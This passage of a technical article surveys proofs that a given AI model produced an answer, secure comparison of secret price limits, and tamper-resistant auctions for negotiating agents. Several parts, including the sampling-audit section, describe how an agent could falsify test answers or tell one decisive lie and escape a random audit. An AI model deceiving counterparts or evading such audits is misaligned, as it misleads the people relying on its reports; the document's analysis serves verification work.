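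The systems also prove different statements. FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second counts every token in its 1,024-token windows, but by default the proof checks only that one token per window is the model's top choice. That is one checked token every 9.3 seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to the speed. But this setting accepts some tokens that are not the model's top choice, so an agent could change some words of its reply and still get a valid proof.

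Unlike Sable, FlashProve does not check the random choice of words, and a reply that someone cut short passes as a complete one. However, its proofs hide the weights and are 6 to 27 times smaller than Sable's.

Like Sable, FlashProve proves an integer version of the model. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from the ordinary floating-point version, and that no reply matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

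### The bill for one bargaining fact

Solberg prices an hour on Sable's chip at $2.50, a public rental rate, so a 92.5-second proof costs 6.4 cents. The other totals in this table are calculated from his measured times.

| What the agent proves | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 6.4 cents |
| A 200-task test, 4,096 tokens per task | 5.1 hours | $13 |
| A 500-task test, 4,096 tokens per task | 12.8 hours | $32 |
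| The same 500 tasks, proved four at a time | 8.8 hours | $22 |
| An 800-task test, 4,096 tokens per task | 20.6 hours | $51 |
| A 500-task test, 16,384 tokens per task | 55 hours | $138 |

For a few cents, a buyer can prove that its agent answered "no" when asked to pay 105. Proving a test score costs more because it takes one such proof per task. Increasing the test from 200 tasks to 800 adds $38 and makes a weaker model much less likely to pass by luck.

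In the dispute over a prize of 100, a strong A that splits the savings equally with B would pay up to 10 for the proof, a tenth of the prize. At that rate, the $32 test is worth buying when the prize exceeds about $320. In a dispute over $10,000, the test would cost A 0.3% of the prize.

The time needed for the proofs may matter more than the price. The parties draw the tasks only after A has committed to its weights, so A cannot prepare the proofs in advance. One chip needs 12.8 hours for 500 tasks, but 50 chips in parallel would finish in about 15 minutes for the same rental cost.

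B's 500 separate proofs total 66 GiB and take 2.6 hours to check on one processor core. A final proof covering all the others would remove most of that burden. Solberg estimates that a first proof of this kind would add about 10% to the proving time, or $3 to the bill. The estimate leaves out grading, which takes little work when the grader compares an answer with a key but may take a lot when it has to run a program that the model wrote.

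### Larger models, hidden weights and longer tasks

The developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish their size, so any estimate of what proofs would cost for them is a guess. In Solberg's measurements, the cost per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights the model uses for each token. If a model used ten times as many as Qwen2.5-32B, the 500-task test would cost about $320. The prover might also need a chip with more memory, because its work on the largest layer must still fit.

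The total number of weights matters much less in a mixture-of-experts model. FlashProve's 400-billion-weight model uses only about 16 billion for each token, and one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can prove its runs. The saving depends on the prover, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, but Sable takes 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, compared with 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its weights. Attention and the commitment to all the weights take nearly as long as they do for Qwen3-32B.

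Hiding the weights does not seem to make proofs much slower. FlashProve hides them and is about as fast as Sable on Solberg's measure. Its commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that the provider has to commit again, because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, and Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time taken to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights.

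With Sable, by contrast, Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, which is 38 tests of 500 tasks.

FlashProve's restrictions make it better suited to tests with short questions and answers. Suppose an agent takes a 500-question multiple-choice test in which each question fits into 1,024 tokens and each answer is a single token. If the agent's model had 400 billion weights, FlashProve could prove all the answers in about 1.3 hours on one H100 while keeping the weights secret. If each answer were 300 tokens long and the parties wanted an exact proof of every token, it would need 150,000 proofs and 387 hours.

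Long tasks are the hardest to prove, because an agent that browses, runs programs and corrects its mistakes may produce far more than 16,384 tokens. Solberg's two timings for 16,384 tokens suggest that about 205 of the 398 seconds grow in proportion to length and about 193 grow with its square. If so, a sequence of 131,072 tokens would take nearly four hours and about $10 to prove, and 500 such tasks would cost about $4,800. These figures are extrapolations, since Sable cannot yet fit even a quarter of that length on its chip. Models that compare each token only with recent ones in most layers would avoid most of the extra cost.

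A system that made a separate proof for every new token would prove the same growing context again each time. DeepProve and zkAgent, another system tested on GPT-2, avoid this by proving an entire generated sequence at once. zkAgent takes about 0.3 seconds per generated token on a server processor.

### Checking a random sample

A prover can save time by committing to the whole computation and proving only randomly chosen parts of it. Anchuri and colleagues take this furthest. In their method, the prover commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those on a few random paths through the network. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and revealing one value takes a few thousandths of a millisecond, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model.

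The proof is about 1.7 MB, nine times the size of zkLLM's, and roughly doubles in size if the client holds only a commitment to the weights. It also reveals the sampled values. The guarantee is weaker because it relies on different models producing distinguishable values. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the scheme for audits and repeated queries, where a provider that cheats regularly can expect a penalty.

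In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) fully prove only a few of a model's blocks. For a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, they proved 5 of 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds. Like most of their timings, this comes from a single run. Two of the five blocks are fixed, and three are chosen at random from the other 161. The chance of catching a provider that cheats in only one of those 161 blocks is less than 2%, rising to about 87% if it cheats in 80 of them.

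These chances hold only if the provider cannot influence which blocks it has to prove. The prototype derives the choice from the provider's commitments, and Song reports that a cheating provider could find a favourable selection in 12.5 milliseconds by trying different ones. The random choice must therefore come from a source the provider does not control. Song also notes that the prototype does not hide the weights.

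FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, also checks only a sample, which is why its default settings tolerate changes to almost half of a reply. But hiding the weights and linking the samples to the rest of the run still makes proving slow. For one reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, Song's prover checked only 153 samples but took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the model took to generate the reply. The number of samples does not grow with the model, so the method should do better on larger models, but Song has not yet made a complete proof with secret weights for a model of 30 billion weights or more.

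To reduce the total proving work, Song suggests that a provider commit to every reply but prove only a random 1% of them. If a company substituted a cheaper model in all 500 of its replies, this would catch it more than 99% of the time. But an agent that tells one decisive lie in a negotiation has a 99% chance of escaping the audit. The audit deters such a lie only if the penalty is more than 99 times what the agent would gain and B can collect it.

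Sampling suits test scores better, because an agent has to falsify many answers to change its score much. Suppose A commits to its answers on 500 tasks and then gives full proofs for 50 chosen at random. The cost falls from $32 to about $3. If A really solved 70% of the tasks and claims 80%, it must have falsified at least 50 answers, and the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.4%. But if A needs only one more correct answer to reach the pass mark, it can falsify that one with a 90% chance of not being caught. The parties can allow for this by setting the pass mark a few tasks higher than the score B needs to see.

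## Comparing two secret reservation values

A buyer and a seller need secure computation to find out whether their price limits overlap while keeping those limits secret. Suppose a seller will take no less than 40 for an item, a buyer will pay no more than 55, and prices are whole numbers from 0 to 127. Any price from 40 to 55 suits both. Both want to know whether a deal is possible before they spend time bargaining, but neither will reveal its limit, because the other side would then hold out for that price.

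*Protocols for Secure Computations* (Yao, 1982) described what cryptographers still call the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Even a perfect solution reveals some information about each limit. Once the seller learns that a deal is possible, it knows that the buyer's limit is at least 40, which rules out 40 of the 128 possible values. The buyer learns that the seller's limit is at most 55, which rules out 72.

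### Yao's protocol

Yao's protocol uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a number with a published key but only the key's owner can decrypt it. For a short example, suppose prices come only in tens from 10 to 60, numbered 1 to 6. The seller's limit is then number 4, and the buyer's is number 5 (50 is the highest of these prices it would pay). The buyer owns the key. Encrypting a number here means cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 187. Decrypting requires the factors of 187, which are easy to find for a number this small but not for one with hundreds of digits.

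1. The seller picks a secret random number, 20, and encrypts it. The cube of 20 is 8,000, which leaves a remainder of 146.
2. Its limit is number 4, so it counts back three places from 146 and sends 143.
3. The buyer decrypts the six numbers from 143 to 148 and gets 99, 155, 117, 20, 148 and 91.
4. It divides each of these by a prime, 41, and keeps the remainders: 17, 32, 35, 20, 25 and 9.
5. Its limit is number 5, so it leaves the first five remainders alone and adds 1 to the sixth. It sends 17, 32, 35, 20, 25 and 10, along with the prime.
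6. The seller looks at the fourth number. It is 20, which matches the seller's secret, so the buyer did not add 1 there and its limit must be at least number 4. The seller tells the buyer that a deal exists.

If the buyer's limit had been number 3, the fourth number would have been 21 and the seller would have known there was no deal.

The buyer learns nothing from the 143, because all six numbers it decrypts look equally random and any of them could be the seller's secret. The seller knows only the fourth decrypted number, which it chose. The seller cannot decrypt 147, so it cannot tell whether the 25 in fifth place is the original remainder or the remainder plus one.

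The buyer uses remainders because the seller could otherwise encrypt each number it received and see which ones the buyer had changed. The buyer must also choose a prime that leaves no two remainders consecutive. If it didn't, adding 1 might make two of the numbers equal, and the seller would know that the buyer's limit lay between them.

The buyer decrypts and sends one number for every possible price, which means six numbers in this example, 128 for the full scale, and a million for prices in cents up to $10,000. Yao pointed out that this makes the protocol impractical for large ranges.

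He also proved that a better method must exist. Two parties can privately compute a yes-or-no function by exchanging an amount of data proportional to the size of a logic circuit that computes it, and a comparison needs only a small circuit. For most functions of two long numbers, however, he showed that the data must grow exponentially with the numbers' length. One of his suggested uses was "oblivious negotiation" over a house. The seller and the buyer each choose a bargaining strategy from a numbered list, and the protocol computes the price those strategies would have led to, or that there is no deal. Neither side learns more about the other's strategy than the outcome implies.

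### Comparing digit by digit

Ivan Damgård, Martin Geisler and Mikkel Krøigaard designed a protocol that compares two numbers through their binary digits. The scale from 0 to 127 takes seven digits, and doubling the range adds only one more. The highest place where two numbers differ determines which is larger, so the protocol looks for a place where the seller has 0, the buyer has 1 and all higher digits agree. For each place *i*, with *a* for the seller's digits and *b* for the buyer's, it computes

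*c*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub> + 1 + 3 × (the number of higher places where the digits differ).

| Place | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer's 55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher places that differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | **0** | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The zero at the 16s place proves that 40 is below 55. No other place can produce a zero, because *c* is zero only where the seller's digit is 0, the buyer's is 1 and all higher digits match. If both limits were 55, there would be no zero even though a deal at 55 is possible, so the buyer should enter one more than its limit, here 56. Comparing 40 with 56 still gives a zero at the 16s place.

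*Lightweight Secure Integer Comparison* (Veugen, 2022) gives a version of the formula without the 3, which works just as well for this test. *A Method for Securely Comparing Integers using Binary Trees* (Tueno, Janneck and Boehm, 2023) gives a more general form in which the 1 can also be −1, to test whether the buyer's number is lower. The first part of the formula can then be negative, and the 3 stops the count of differing places from cancelling it.

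Neither party can compute *c* alone, because each has only its own digits. The protocol therefore uses an encryption scheme in which multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The buyer encrypts its seven digits so that only it can decrypt them, and sends them to the seller. The seller combines them with its own digits to produce encryptions of the seven values of *c*, but cannot read any of them.

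The seller can't return these as they are. The buyer would decrypt a zero in the third position and learn that the seller's limit starts with the digits 010, which means it lies between 32 and 47. So the seller shuffles the list to hide the zero's position. The other values would still reveal something about the pattern of differences, so the seller also multiplies each value by a random number.

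In this example the arithmetic can be modulo 23, since *c* never exceeds 20. If the seller multiplies the seven values by 17, 4, 9, 20, 8, 3 and 11, the results are 17, 4, 0, 8, 2, 4 and 17, and the buyer might receive them in the order 4, 17, 8, 0, 2, 17, 4. Multiplying by a random non-zero number modulo a prime turns every non-zero value into a random non-zero value but leaves zero unchanged. The buyer therefore learns only that the list contains a zero, and tells the seller that a deal exists.

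The seller's limit of 40 is better protected than the buyer's limit of 55. The seller sees the buyer's digits only in encrypted form, so the 55 stays secret as long as nobody can break the encryption. The buyer receives only random values and possibly a zero, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the 40.

*Homomorphic encryption and secure comparison* (Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard, 2008) reports that the protocol took 0.28 seconds to compare two 16-digit binary numbers. Their note *A correction to "Efficient and Secure Comparison for On-Line Auctions"* (2008) warns that the original encryption scheme is insecure without a small fix. Veugen later sped up the comparison by observing that *c* can be zero only where the seller's digit is 0, so the seller can put random numbers in the other places instead of calculating them. Tueno and colleagues report at least 45% less running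 time than the original protocol, and about 10% less than a version that Veugen had improved.

### Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

Garbled circuits can compute any function privately, and for a comparison they need very little data. The comparison circuit works upwards from the lowest binary digit and keeps one bit, *t*, which is 1 if the buyer's digits so far make a number at least as high as the seller's. It starts at 1, so equal limits count as a deal. Wherever the two digits differ, *t* becomes the buyer's digit; otherwise it stays the same. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 55, *t* is 1 after the first three places, falls to 0 at the 8s place, returns to 1 at the 16s place and stays 1 at the 32s place.

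One formula covers both cases:

new *t* = *b* XOR ((*a* XOR *t*) AND (*b* XOR *t*)).

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and AND gives 1 if both are 1. If the digits differ, one of the two brackets is 0, so the AND gives 0 and the result is *b*. If they are the same, the AND gives *b* XOR *t*, and the outer XOR then gives *t*. Each digit needs only one AND gate. Kolesnikov, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *Improved Garbled Circuit Building Blocks and Applications to Auctions and Computing Minima*, reported comparison circuits about half the size of earlier ones.

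The seller then garbles the circuit. For each wire, it generates two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Suppose an AND gate's first input has the labels 513 for 0 and 208 for 1, its second input has 774 and 096, and its output has 350 and 621. For each of the four combinations of inputs, the seller encrypts the correct output label with the two corresponding input labels. It then shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends them to the buyer.

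If the buyer holds 208 and 774, it can decrypt only the entry for those two labels, which gives 350. It doesn't know that 350 stands for 0, but it can use 350 as an input label at the next gate. According to *Privacy-Free Garbled Circuits*, one of the main properties of Yao's garbling scheme is that whoever evaluates the circuit cannot learn the values on its internal wires. The seller reveals what the labels mean only for the last wire, where one of them means "deal".

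The seller can send the labels for its own digits, because they look random to the buyer. The buyer also needs the labels for its own digits, but asking for them would reveal the digits, and receiving both labels for each wire would let it test other numbers. Oblivious transfer solves this by letting the receiver choose one of the sender's two messages without learning the other, while the sender does not find out which one it chose. Schneider (2015), in *Optimizations of Generic Protocols for Semi-Honest Adversaries*, calls it an essential building block for secure computation.

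One way to do it uses the same trick as Yao's protocol. Suppose the label for 0 is 60, the label for 1 is 110, and the buyer's digit is 1. The encryption is the same as before, but now the seller owns the key.

1. The seller sends two random numbers, 25 for the digit 0 and 90 for the digit 1.
2. The buyer picks a secret number, 20, and encrypts it to 146. It adds the 90 and sends the total, which is 236, or 49 modulo 187.
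3. The seller subtracts 25 and 90 in turn, which gives 24 and 146 modulo 187, and decrypts both. It gets 150 and 20, and cannot tell which is the buyer's secret.
4. It adds these to the two labels and sends 23 (60 + 150, modulo 187) and 130.
5. The buyer subtracts 20 from 130 and gets its label, 110. It cannot recover the other label because it does not know the 150.

### What a comparison costs

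Early garbled circuits needed four encrypted entries for each gate. *Improved Garbled Circuit* (Kolesnikov and Schneider, 2008) eliminated the entries for XOR gates. The seller chooses the two labels on every wire to differ by the same secret pattern of bits, so the buyer can XOR its two input labels to get the correct output label without a table. The half-gates method in *Two Halves Make a Whole* (Zahur, Rosulek and Evans, 2015) keeps this property and reduces each AND gate to two entries. At 16 bytes per entry, each AND gate takes 32 bytes, so the tables for a seven-bit comparison take 224 bytes.

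The oblivious transfers and the seller's own labels account for more data than the tables. Veugen puts the total data for an efficient garbled comparison at 19 times the key length per digit, or about 2.1 kB for seven digits with 128-bit keys.

The next table uses the shorter keys in Veugen's comparison (1,024 bits for public-key encryption and 80 bits for garbling). Longer keys would increase every figure. The row for Yao's protocol gives figures calculated with the same 1,024-bit keys.

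| Protocol | Data for 7 binary digits (128 prices) | Data for 32 binary digits (4.3 billion prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Yao's original protocol | 8.4 kB | 275 GB |
| Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard | 1.8 kB | 8.2 kB |
| Garbled circuit | 1.3 kB | 6.1 kB |

Veugen's own protocol uses the same running bit as the circuit but keeps it encrypted throughout. For seven digits, it needs about a tenth of the multiplications in Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard's protocol. But the parties have to exchange messages once per digit instead of once in total, so it works better on small devices than over slow connections.

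All of these comparisons take a tiny fraction of the resources needed to prove a model's output. Sable's 92.5-second proof of a 4,096-token run contains more than 60,000 times as much data as the 2.1 kB comparison. If two agents use both tools, the proofs account for almost all of the resources used.

### Parties who break the rules

These protocols assume that both parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the instructions but may try to learn more from the messages they receive. An agent with money at stake may not follow the instructions.

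In Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard's protocol, the seller holds encryptions of all the buyer's digits. A dishonest seller could replace the seven values of *c* with an encryption of 1 minus the buyer's 32s digit and six random non-zero numbers. If that digit was 1, the buyer would find a zero and announce that a deal exists. The seller would then know a digit of its choice instead of the answer to the agreed question. The buyer could also lie about whether it found a zero.

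A seller could likewise garble a different circuit, such as one that outputs the buyer's 32s digit, and the buyer would not notice because it sees only random labels. One defence is to make the seller prepare many garbled copies of the circuit. If the seller prepares 40, the buyer picks 20 at random, has the seller reveal all their labels, and checks that those copies are correct. The buyer then evaluates the other 20 and accepts the majority answer. To control the majority, the seller has to falsify at least 11 copies, and the chance that the buyer checks none of them is about one in 14,000. The tables now take only about 9 kB, and more copies would lower the risk further.

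Alternatively, each party could attach a zero-knowledge proof to every message, showing that it followed the protocol. The buyer would prove that each encrypted digit is 0 or 1, and the seller would prove that it calculated its reply from those digits and a single number of its own.

Yao showed in 1982 that two parties can make successful cheating as unlikely as they like by exchanging more data. He noted that a protocol can at best prevent every form of cheating except entering a false number. Whether a party has a reason to enter its true limit depends on how the answer affects the price.

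### Learning the answer and leaving

The buyer learns the answer first in both protocols, because it decrypts the result in Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard's protocol and evaluates the circuit in the garbled-circuit protocol. It can then leave without telling the seller. The buyer would know that the seller's limit is at most 55, while the seller would know only that the buyer had gone. Standard definitions of two-party security allow this, and cryptographers call the resulting guarantee "security with abort".

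Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors are Faulty*, proved that some version of this problem is unavoidable. His theorem is about two parties who want to agree on a random bit. Throughout the exchange, each party must have a default answer ready in case the other stops replying. The two defaults are independent before any messages are sent, so they match only by chance, but at the end they always match. Some message must therefore make a match more likely, and a party that already knows its own default can decide whether to send that message or quit, depending on which result it prefers.

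Cleve showed that in a protocol with *r* rounds, one party can always shift the other's result away from even odds by at least 1/(8*r* + 2), which is about 1.2 percentage points for 10 rounds. More rounds reduce the bias but can't remove it. The theorem also applies when two agents draw random test tasks by revealing secret numbers.

Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008), in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness, meaning that if either party gets the answer, so does the other. The millionaires' problem is one of these functions if the range is small. Cryptographers had taken Cleve's result to mean that two parties could compute nothing interesting this way.

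In this protocol, the parties first run an ordinary secure computation that splits the answer into pieces, then exchange the pieces over a series of rounds, one for each possible price. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 55, the seller learns the answer in round 40 and the buyer learns it in round 55. Neither can tell from the messages when the other has learned it.

If the seller quits early, the buyer treats the number of the round in which the seller left as the seller's limit. Suppose the seller learns in round 40 that a deal exists and leaves in round 41. The buyer compares 41 with its own limit of 55 and also concludes that a deal exists. The result would be the same if the seller left at any other point before the buyer learned the answer, because the round number can't be above 55.

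If the seller's limit were 60, the buyer would learn first, in round 55, that there was no deal. If the buyer then left in round 58, the seller would assume that the buyer's limit was 57, one less than the round number, and would also conclude that there was no deal. A party that leaves before learning the answer gains nothing, because the other side proceeds as if that party had entered a different number.

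However, the number of rounds grows with the range of possible prices, as the amount of data does in Yao's original protocol. If each round took 50 milliseconds, 128 prices would need about 6 seconds and a million prices about 14 hours. Two agents could agree on a coarse price scale to reduce the rounds, but they might then miss a deal if their limits are close together.

For larger ranges, the parties can release the answer gradually, so that whenever one leaves, both need a similar amount of computing to work out the rest. This is only partial fairness, since an agent with faster hardware finishes first. Gordon and colleagues also note that full fairness is possible for any function if most participants are honest. A buyer and a seller could therefore bring in a third participant to help run the protocol without learning either limit, but they would have to trust it not to side with one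 of them. The buyer and seller could also each pay a deposit that they lose if they leave early, provided someone can establish who left.

### Tying the number to a model

Protection against cheating ensures that each party uses one number consistently, but the number could come from anywhere. A zero-knowledge proof can show that it came from a particular model. The buyer and seller would proceed as follows:

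1. Each publishes commitments to its agent's weights and to the agent's private instructions.
2. They agree on an exact question, such as "What is the most you would pay for this item?" for the buyer and its counterpart for the seller. They also require a whole number from 0 to 127 and fix the rule for choosing words, so that each agent has exactly one valid answer.
3. Each agent answers in private. Instead of announcing its answer, it publishes a commitment to it.
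4. Each proves in zero knowledge that its committed weights and instructions, given the agreed question, produce the number in that commitment.
5. Each checks the other's proof, and they run a comparison that accepts only the two committed numbers.

For the last step, the parties can build the check into the garbled circuit. Each enters its number and the random string it used in the commitment. The circuit hashes each pair and gives an answer only if both hashes match the published digests. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 takes about 22,000 AND gates, so computing two hashes increases the tables from 224 bytes to about 1.4 MB, not counting any protection against a falsified circuit. That is about 1% of the size of a Sable proof.

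The agents can also avoid hashing by using encrypted digits as the commitments, since nobody can decrypt the same ciphertext to two different numbers. *Practical and secure solutions for integer comparison* describes a protocol that takes both numbers as lists of encrypted digits and returns the encrypted result of the comparison. Decryption requires the parties' cooperation, and the protocol protects against parties who actively cheat. Each agent would prove that the digits it encrypted are those of its model's answer, and could not change them afterwards.

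Existing provers would have to be modified to produce the proof in step 4. In Sable, for example, the model's output is part of the public statement. The prover would instead have to keep the answer secret and prove that it matches the commitment, which adds one hash or a few encryptions to a proof that already covers billions of lookups. FlashProve, which hides the weights, is the better starting point. At its speed, the proof would probably take about 9 seconds of chip time per agent if the question is short and the answer is a single token.

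The combined protocol prevents a buyer whose model answered 55 from entering 45 in the comparison, though the committed instructions may still contain a false limit. It also limits what a party can gain by leaving early. A buyer that learns the answer, quits and asks to restart must enter 55 again, so it cannot search for the seller's limit by repeatedly quitting and trying new values.

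## From a yes or no to a price: private auctions and the incentive to misreport

A secure comparison can show a seller whose limit is 40 and a buyer whose limit is 55 that a deal is possible, but they still need a price. A garbled circuit can also compute one, for example by outputting the midpoint of the two limits, 47.5, whenever the buyer's limit is at least the seller's. (The buyer could then work out the seller's limit by doubling the price and subtracting 55, but by then they would have a deal.) The harder problem is that each party might do better by entering a false limit. Whether a party gains by misreporting depends on the pricing rule, and the best-known rule that removes this incentive needs more than one bidder.

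### An auction without a trusted auctioneer

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a buyer values an item at $1,000. Its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the highest rival bid is $900, any bid above $900 wins the item for $900, and any lower bid misses a $100 gain. If the highest rival bid is $1,100, the buyer could win only by paying more than the item is worth to it. Bidding $1,000 is therefore best whatever the others do.

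This reasoning assumes an honest auctioneer. *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design* (Naor, Pinkas and Sumner, 1999) describes an imaginary auction site called eSleaze.com. A buyer bids $1,000, wins, and learns that the second-highest bid was $999, which the site may have invented. In another example, the second-highest bid is $600, so the buyer pays that, but the next day the site offers an identical item with a minimum price of $999.

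They propose splitting the auctioneer's job between two organisations. The auctioneer runs the sale, and an auction issuer, such as a bank, supplies the garbled circuit that computes the result.

1. The issuer garbles a circuit that finds the highest bidder and the second-highest bid. It can do this before the auction starts.
2. Each bidder sends the auctioneer one encrypted message. The issuer can decrypt part of the message, but that part does not reveal the bid.
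3. The auctioneer forwards those parts to the issuer, which sends back the circuit and the data needed to recover the labels for the bids.
4. The auctioneer evaluates the circuit and announces the winner and the price.

The labels reach the auctioneer through a variant of oblivious transfer in which the bidder chooses each label and the auctioneer receives it. Neither organisation alone learns anything about the bids beyond the result, but together they could read all of them.

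Bidders can check the result. The issuer signs a table of scrambled output labels, and the auctioneer can produce labels that match the table only by evaluating the circuit. The issuer also signs a list of hashes of the messages it received, so a bidder can confirm that the auctioneer did not drop its bid. The encryption must be non-malleable, meaning nobody can turn an encrypted bid into a related one without reading it. Otherwise an auctioneer could change some digits of a bid without seeing it.

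The circuit needs about 30 table entries for each binary digit of each bid. With 1,000 bidders and a million possible prices, that comes to 600,000 entries, or 6 MB. *Fully private auctions in a constant number of rounds* (2003) removes the need for an issuer as well, because the bidders compute the result themselves.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

In January 2008, Danish farmers used secure computation to set a price for contracts to deliver sugar beet to Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor. The European Union had cut its support for the crop, and the industry needed to move contracts to the farms that could grow beet most profitably. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the exchange they built for this in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*

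It was a double auction, with many buyers and many sellers. Each farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and all trades took place at the price where total demand came closest to total supply.

The farmers did not want Danisco to run the auction, because the bids would show how productive and financially secure each of them was, and Danisco could have used that in contract negotiations with them. Danisco would not leave the auction to the growers' association, because some farmers had pledged their contracts as security for debts to the company. Hiring a consultancy as a neutral auctioneer would have been very expensive, so three servers shared the job, one each for Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system.

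Each farmer's computer split every quantity into three shares, as the three firms did with their numbers of security incidents, but by a different method. To share the number 30, it could pick a slope at random, say 12, and give the three servers the values of 30 + 12*t* at *t* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 42, 54 and 66. Any two servers could work out the line from their shares and recover the 30, but one share alone is consistent with every possible quantity. The real system calculated modulo a large prime, so even the size of a share revealed nothing. Adding two such lines gives another line, so the servers could again add up their shares to get shares of the total without seeing any bid.

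To find the price, the servers securely compared total demand with total supply at the middle of the price range, moved to the upper half if demand was larger and to the lower half if it was smaller, and repeated this about 12 times. They could safely publish the result of each comparison because anyone who knows the final price can infer that demand exceeded supply at lower prices and fell short at higher ones.

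The auction had 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The computation took about 30 minutes, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*. Most of that time was spent decrypting the shares (Talviste 2015, *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*). About 80% of the farmers who responded to a survey said it was important to them to keep their bids confidential.

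Bogetoft and colleagues considered a simpler design, in which one server would strip the names from the bids and another would read them and find the price. They rejected it because the anonymous bids would still show how much farmers were willing to trade at other prices, which would be valuable to a monopolist. Their own system was secure only if the servers followed the protocol, and it had no protection against bidders who tampered with the software. Both choices were reasonable for organisations that did not suspect each other of sabotage, but rival AI agents would need stronger protocols.

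Denmark used the system again in later years. Talviste also describes Energiauktion.dk, which runs similar auctions for small and medium-sized companies that buy electricity. Its servers compute over the public internet, while the three sugar-beet servers were connected in one place. An Estonian industry association used secure computation twice in 2011 to compare its members' finances, then switched to a more open method because its board saw no need for the extra privacy. Splitting a secret between servers protects it only if different people control them, and although three companies hosted the Estonian servers, one person administered all of them and could have reconstructed the data.

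Bogetoft and Nielsen (2012), in *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts*, list negotiation among the other possible uses of the technology.

### Cheating that no bidder can detect

Most auctioneers see the bids, and Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, ask when an auctioneer who sees them can profit by breaking its own rules. They assume that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, and they consider only safe deviations, which leave every bidder with an innocent explanation for what it observed. For example, if a bidder offers $100 in a second-price auction, the auctioneer can charge $99 even when the second-highest bid was lower, because the bidder can't rule out that someone bid $99. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

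An auction is credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from a safe deviation. Akbarpour and Li show that an auction cannot be credible and also have two other attractive properties, at least among auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only the winner.

| Auction | Takes a single round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is always best | Auctioneer has no profitable safe deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
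| First-price (winner pays its own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so it knows exactly what it should pay. In an ascending auction the auctioneer can still invent bids, but an invented bid may drive out the last real bidder and leave the item unsold. If the auction starts at the minimum price that is best for the seller, this risk outweighs the possible gain.

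The result for first-price auctions assumes that bidders know the seller's cost. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that if the cost is private, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible. Suppose a seller has a cost of 40 and would earn most on average by rejecting every bid below 84. If the best bid is 70, the seller would rather accept it, and the bidder cannot object because a seller with a lower cost would have had a lower minimum. Bidders who expect this will bid less. A seller can avoid the problem by committing to its minimum price before the bids arrive.

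Commitments can also repair the second-price auction, but the obvious design is not enough. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) starts with that design, in which every bidder commits to a bid, the auctioneer passes all the commitments to all the bidders, and then everyone reveals. The auctioneer can no longer invent a second-highest bid after seeing the others, but it can commit to fake bids in advance and reveal only those that raise the winner's price.

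Suppose there is one real buyer, who values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer reveals a bid of 2, the auctioneer reveals its fake bid too, and the buyer, who wins ties, pays 2. If the buyer reveals a bid of 1, the auctioneer keeps the fake bid hidden and collects 1. The dishonest auctioneer therefore earns 1.5 on average.

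Cancelling the auction whenever someone fails to reveal a bid would let a lost connection or a malicious bidder stop any sale. Restarting would be worse, since the auctioneer has by then seen the real bids. In Ferreira and Weinberg's design, anyone who does not reveal pays a fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, hiding the fake bid brings in 1 and costs 1. The auctioneer's average income falls back to 1, so it gains nothing by cheating.

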